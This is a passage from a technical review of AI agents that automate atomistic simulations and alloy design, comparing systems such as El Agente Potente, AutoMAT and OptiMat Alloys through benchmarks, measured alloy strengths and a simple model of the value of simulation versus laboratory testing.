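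Several groups have continued to develop agents that write scripts. *An Agentic Orchestration of Atomistic Simulations* (2026) describes one that selects a potential, writes a LAMMPS script and runs it from a single prompt. Experienced users can supply their own potential. In *An Extensible Agentic Framework for Expert-Level Automation of Atomistic Simulations* (2026), a coordinating agent distributes the work, and a tool automatically test-runs each LAMMPS script to check its syntax. The test run catches a misspelt command but not an unsuitable potential. In November, researchers at Argonne and Sandia presented another multi-agent system, which Mohanty, Du and colleagues (2026) describe in *ChatAtom*.

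### Fixed procedures with room for new code

Vriza and colleagues argue that several specialised agents are more robust than one, the opposite of the reasoning behind OptiMat Alloys' single agent. One research group has built both kinds of system. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026) replaced the group's earlier team of agents with typed execution graphs, which are flow charts written in code. Each step accepts only a certain kind of data, and the language model is called only at a few decision points. On six university-level quantum chemistry exercises, the new design performed better, cut the cost of the language model by 80% and ran 4.5 times as fast. The group changed more than the number of agents, so the comparison doesn't settle the argument, but it suggests that much of the conversation between agents was unnecessary.

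The same family of programs now includes one for learned potentials. *El Agente Potente* (Ko, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes this University of Toronto system, released in September. The user supplies a request and, if needed, a folder of crystal structures. For standard tasks, the language model plans the work and selects calculations, and ordinary code carries them out. If no ready-made procedure fits, a coding agent writes a new program that calls the same tested functions. OptiMat Alloys has no such coding mode, so its users can ask only for what its seven tools provide.

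To test whether the language model affected the numbers, Ko and colleagues had the agent compute stiffness and heat capacity for 500 crystals five times, and did the same with a script written by hand. The results were nearly identical. One compound, YbZn₂P₂, occasionally failed in both, and the agent recorded the failure and continued with the other crystals.

In a test of the coding mode, the agent compared three potentials on 1,000 crystals with known stiffness, and all 3,000 calculations finished. The average error in the bulk modulus was 14.0 GPa for MatterSim, 15.7 for MACE and 16.9 for ORB. For the shear modulus, ORB had the smallest error (13.9 GPa) and MACE the largest (15.2). ORB, which seemed to underestimate the stiffness of CoCrFeNi, is about as accurate as the others across many crystals, so a general ranking of potentials is a poor guide to their accuracy for one particular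 alloy.

Ko and colleagues also compared their fixed procedure with a freer agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, which they gave written instructions for atomic simulations. In each of five runs, both systems had to estimate how much carbon dioxide a porous crystal called HKUST-1 absorbs at 25 °C.

| | Claude Code | El Agente Potente | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide absorbed (mmol/g) | 1.25 ± 0.57 | 1.88 ± 0.12 | 4.1–4.2 |
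| Heat released (kJ/mol) | 13.8 ± 0.8 | 22.8 ± 0.5 | 20–30 |
| Language-model cost per run | $0.64 ± 0.14 | $0.15 ± 0.003 | – |

The fixed procedure cost a quarter as much, and its results varied far less. Claude Code planned the calculation from scratch each time and considered relaxing the crystal first in only two of the five runs. But even the more consistent system found less than half the measured amount of carbon dioxide. Ko and colleagues warn that the simulations were short and that the two systems used different potentials, so the table shows consistency better than it shows accuracy.

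El Agente Potente also checks each candidate's stability against competing compounds, which OptiMat Alloys does not do. It looks up these compounds in the Materials Project and computes their energies with the same potential. It then calculates how far the candidate lies above the convex hull, the lowest energy that any mixture of these compounds can reach at the same overall composition. A candidate far above the hull will tend to decompose. The same check would show whether a mixture of known compounds has a lower energy than a random alloy such as CoCrFeNi, which OptiMat Alloys compares only with pure metals and with other crystal structures.

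In one demonstration, the agent was asked for five "novel and reasonable" perovskites, a family of crystals used in solar cells. It searched the literature, proposed five compositions and calculated that their energies were 15 to 58 meV/atom above the convex hull. According to Ko and colleagues, earlier computational studies had already identified all five as candidates. They reasonably present this agreement as a sign that the agent works for screening, but the agent didn't find anything novel.

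### Asking the model for a composition

In OptiMat Alloys, the user chooses the alloy and the program computes its properties. *From Phase Prediction to Phase Design* (Peivaste and Belouettar, 2026) describes the reverse approach, in which the user names a crystal structure and the language model (Gemini 3 Flash) looks for high-entropy alloys that should form it.

The model proposes a composition and calls a tool to check that it has at least four elements and no more than 50% of any one. Another tool estimates the probability that the alloy forms FCC crystals, BCC crystals, a mixture of the two, or BCC with an additional compound. The model uses these probabilities to explain which metals seem to help and to adjust the composition. It can also get a suggestion from a conventional search program. Each run lasts up to 25 steps.

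The probabilities come from a collection of decision trees that Peivaste and Belouettar trained on laboratory records of alloys. The full set had 4,753 records, and the trees correctly classified 94.7% of the alloys held back for testing. The predictor is very fast because it doesn't simulate atoms. It can also recognise mixtures of structures, which a single block in OptiMat Alloys cannot represent, but it doesn't provide energy, density or stiffness.

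To test the agent, Peivaste and Belouettar measured the share of its best proposals that closely resembled a held-back alloy in 13 calculated features, such as average atomic radius. Over ten runs for each target, the share averaged 38% for FCC, 18% for BCC and 38% for the mixture. Two lucky runs account for almost nine tenths of the BCC total. Random search and a standard optimisation method scored almost zero, even though they used the predictor more often.

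The two conventional methods easily found FCC and BCC alloys that the predictor rated above 95%. Those alloys were unlike any in the records. Some might form the right structure, but a predictor trained on known alloys is least reliable for unfamiliar ones, and nobody has made any of them.

Without the prompt's advice on which metals favour which structure, the agent's score rose from 38% to 43% for FCC, from 12% to 69% for BCC and from 48% to 61% for the mixture, in five runs each. The model had fallen back on well-known alloys, and 85% of its confident FCC proposals belonged to the Cantor family. The test therefore rewards recalling the literature. An agent that proposed new alloys would score badly on it, and only making those alloys could show whether the proposals were any good. Peivaste and Belouettar acknowledge both points and have not yet made any of the proposed alloys.

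### What AutoMAT's developers made and measured

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) took that step in *Autonomous Multi-objective Alloy Design through Simulation-guided Optimization*. Their system, AutoMAT, comes mainly from Nanyang Technological University in Singapore. Its language model, GPT-4o, only recommends a family of alloys and picks a starting composition from a handbook, which takes minutes and costs less than a dollar. In a published example, its output lists a strength of up to 800 megapascals (MPa) for magnesium alloys, more than twice the value of the magnesium alloy in the team's own comparison. Such errors do limited harm because the language model doesn't calculate the final recipe.

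A numerical search then changes the composition in small steps. At each step, Thermo-Calc predicts the density and the yield strength, the stress at which a metal starts to deform permanently. A simple formula fitted to handbook alloys corrects the predicted strength. For titanium alloys, the team had only nine suitable handbook entries.

The team made two recommended alloys in each of two families, along with the starting alloys. They melted the metals at least seven times to mix them, cast them into rods, cut out test bars and pulled at least three bars of each alloy until they broke.

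| Alloy (atomic %) | Predicted yield strength (MPa) | Measured yield strength (MPa) | Stretch before breaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ti86.3 Al1.8 V7.6 Fe4.3 (start) | 770 | 831 | 7.0% |
| Ti82.8 Al13.0 V4.0 Fe0.2 | 771 | 865 | 4.3% |
| Ti81.4 Al16.8 V1.6 Fe0.2 | 772 | 943 | 3.6% |
| Al11.2 Co22.2 Cr22.2 Fe22.2 Ni22.2 (start) | 532 | 305 | 56% |
| Al14.5 Co27.0 Cr21.5 Fe13.0 Ni24.0 | 784 | 378 | 25% |
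| Al14.5 Co27.0 Cr21.0 Fe13.5 Ni24.0 | 783 | 397 | 26% |

The best titanium alloy has a density of 4.32 g/cm³, 8.1% lower than the starting alloy, Ti-185 (4.70 g/cm³). It is also about 13% stronger but stretches only half as far before it breaks. Yang and colleagues consider that loss acceptable for a light, strong material.

The comparison applies only to cast metal without further treatment. In the handbook data that GPT-4o extracted, Ti-185 has a yield strength of 1,380 MPa, presumably after heat treatment, so the new alloy isn't stronger than Ti-185 at its best. Heat treatment might strengthen the new alloy too, but the team didn't test this. They report a strength-to-weight ratio of 243 kilonewton-metres per kilogram, which fits the alloy's maximum strength of 1,053 MPa. Using its yield strength instead would give about 218.

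Yang and colleagues report a 28.2% increase in yield strength for the high-entropy alloy. Their table of measurements lists increases of 24% and 30% for the two new alloys, and it is unclear how they arrived at 28.2%. They also write that the alloy kept its high ductility. It stretched by 25%, which is still a lot for a cast metal, but the starting alloy stretched by 56%.

AutoMAT found better alloys even though its strength predictions were poor. The predicted strengths of the new high-entropy alloys were about twice the measured ones, and the alloy predicted to be slightly stronger was actually weaker. AutoMAT ranked the three titanium alloys correctly by strength, but a random guess would do so one time in six, and the predicted strengths differed by only 2 MPa while the measured ones differed by 112 MPa. The density predictions were much better, and the best titanium alloy's measured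 density was within 1% of the prediction.

These are real alloys with measured improvements, which none of the other agents above has produced. But they don't show that OptiMat Alloys would succeed at the same task. It doesn't compute yield strength, and X-rays showed that all six cast alloys contained two kinds of crystal.

### The developers' survey of twenty agents

Hu and Turlo surveyed 20 AI agents for materials science and chemistry to show what OptiMat Alloys adds. Thirteen could run atomic or quantum-chemical simulations. The others predicted properties from data, searched existing knowledge or controlled laboratory equipment. According to the survey, none of the 20 wrote its results to a lasting, shared database, and those that simulated atoms used one learned potential and one arrangement of the atoms.

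OptiMat Alloys keeps every result and offers three families of potentials. But its database wasn't shared either when the survey appeared, so it would also have failed the survey's full criterion.

The point about single potentials is now out of date, since El Agente Potente ran three potentials in one study. It can also optionally save a record of its work in a knowledge graph, a database of linked facts. Vriza and colleagues put all their agents' simulation data and chat logs in Zenodo, a public archive, but only once, for a publication. OptiMat Alloys would still differ from these agents if its developers complete a database that many users fill automatically.

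In the survey, Hu and Turlo also scored how hard each system is to install, on a 1-to-10 scale they devised. The average was 4.8, and they gave their own program a 2. They gave AtomAgents and LAMMPS-Agents, the code behind Argonne's system, an 8 each because users have to compile LAMMPS or set up access to a computing cluster.

The score of 2 seems fair, though it is risky to let developers grade themselves on their own scale. The gap of 2.8 points means less, because the steps on such a scale aren't equal units, which makes an average of them hard to interpret. OptiMat Alloys also isn't the easiest system on the list, since LangSim, another agent for atomic simulations, scored 2 as well, and systems that run on a website scored 1. But one such website, AGAPI-Agents, accepts at most 50 atoms, too few even for the 54-atom blocks that Hu and Turlo used for their six-metal alloys.

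Installation may soon matter less. Current AI agents can carry out long software tasks, and many could probably install LAMMPS for a user who has never compiled a program. That would remove much of the difference between a 2 and an 8, but it wouldn't help the user choose a potential or notice a bad result.

### When testing becomes the slow step

AutoMAT's search took less than a week for the titanium alloy and two weeks for the high-entropy alloy. Making and testing alloys typically takes several weeks, and AutoMAT's team tested only two new ones in each family. A workstation running OptiMat Alloys could compute the full set of properties for about 190 alloys in four weeks, so faster simulation would only add to the number of alloys waiting to be made and tested.

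A simple model shows how much a laboratory could gain from more simulations or more tests. Suppose a program predicts the strength of n alloys, and the laboratory makes only the one with the highest prediction. If the strengths follow a bell curve, that alloy will on average exceed the mean by

gain = ρ σ m(n)

where σ is the standard deviation of the true strengths, ρ is the correlation between predicted and true strength, and m(n) is the average maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve. This maximum grows slowly, from 2.5 for 100 alloys to 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000.

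Yang and colleagues list predicted and measured strengths for six published alloys of four or five metals, and the correlation between the two is about 0.6. Six alloys are too few for a reliable estimate, but 0.6 is a plausible value to use in the model. The expected gains below use ρ = 0.6 and an assumed σ of 100 MPa.

| Alloys simulated | Alloys made and tested | Best alloy's expected gain over the mean |
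|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 190 MPa |
| 10,000 | 1 | 230 MPa |
| 1,000 | 10 | 280 MPa |

In this model, nine more tests increase the gain more than nine thousand more simulations do. The tests also provide data to correct the predictions, which would raise ρ for the next round. Simulation is still useful, because a laboratory that picked ten alloys at random would gain only about 150 MPa. But its value depends on its accuracy, and a program that predicts stiffness and energy may be a poor guide to strength.

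Sputtered films, like the six-metal one Hu and Turlo used for comparison, let researchers test more alloys without melting each composition separately. But pores and rapid growth can distort the measurements, so researchers would still have to melt any promising composition in a furnace and test it.
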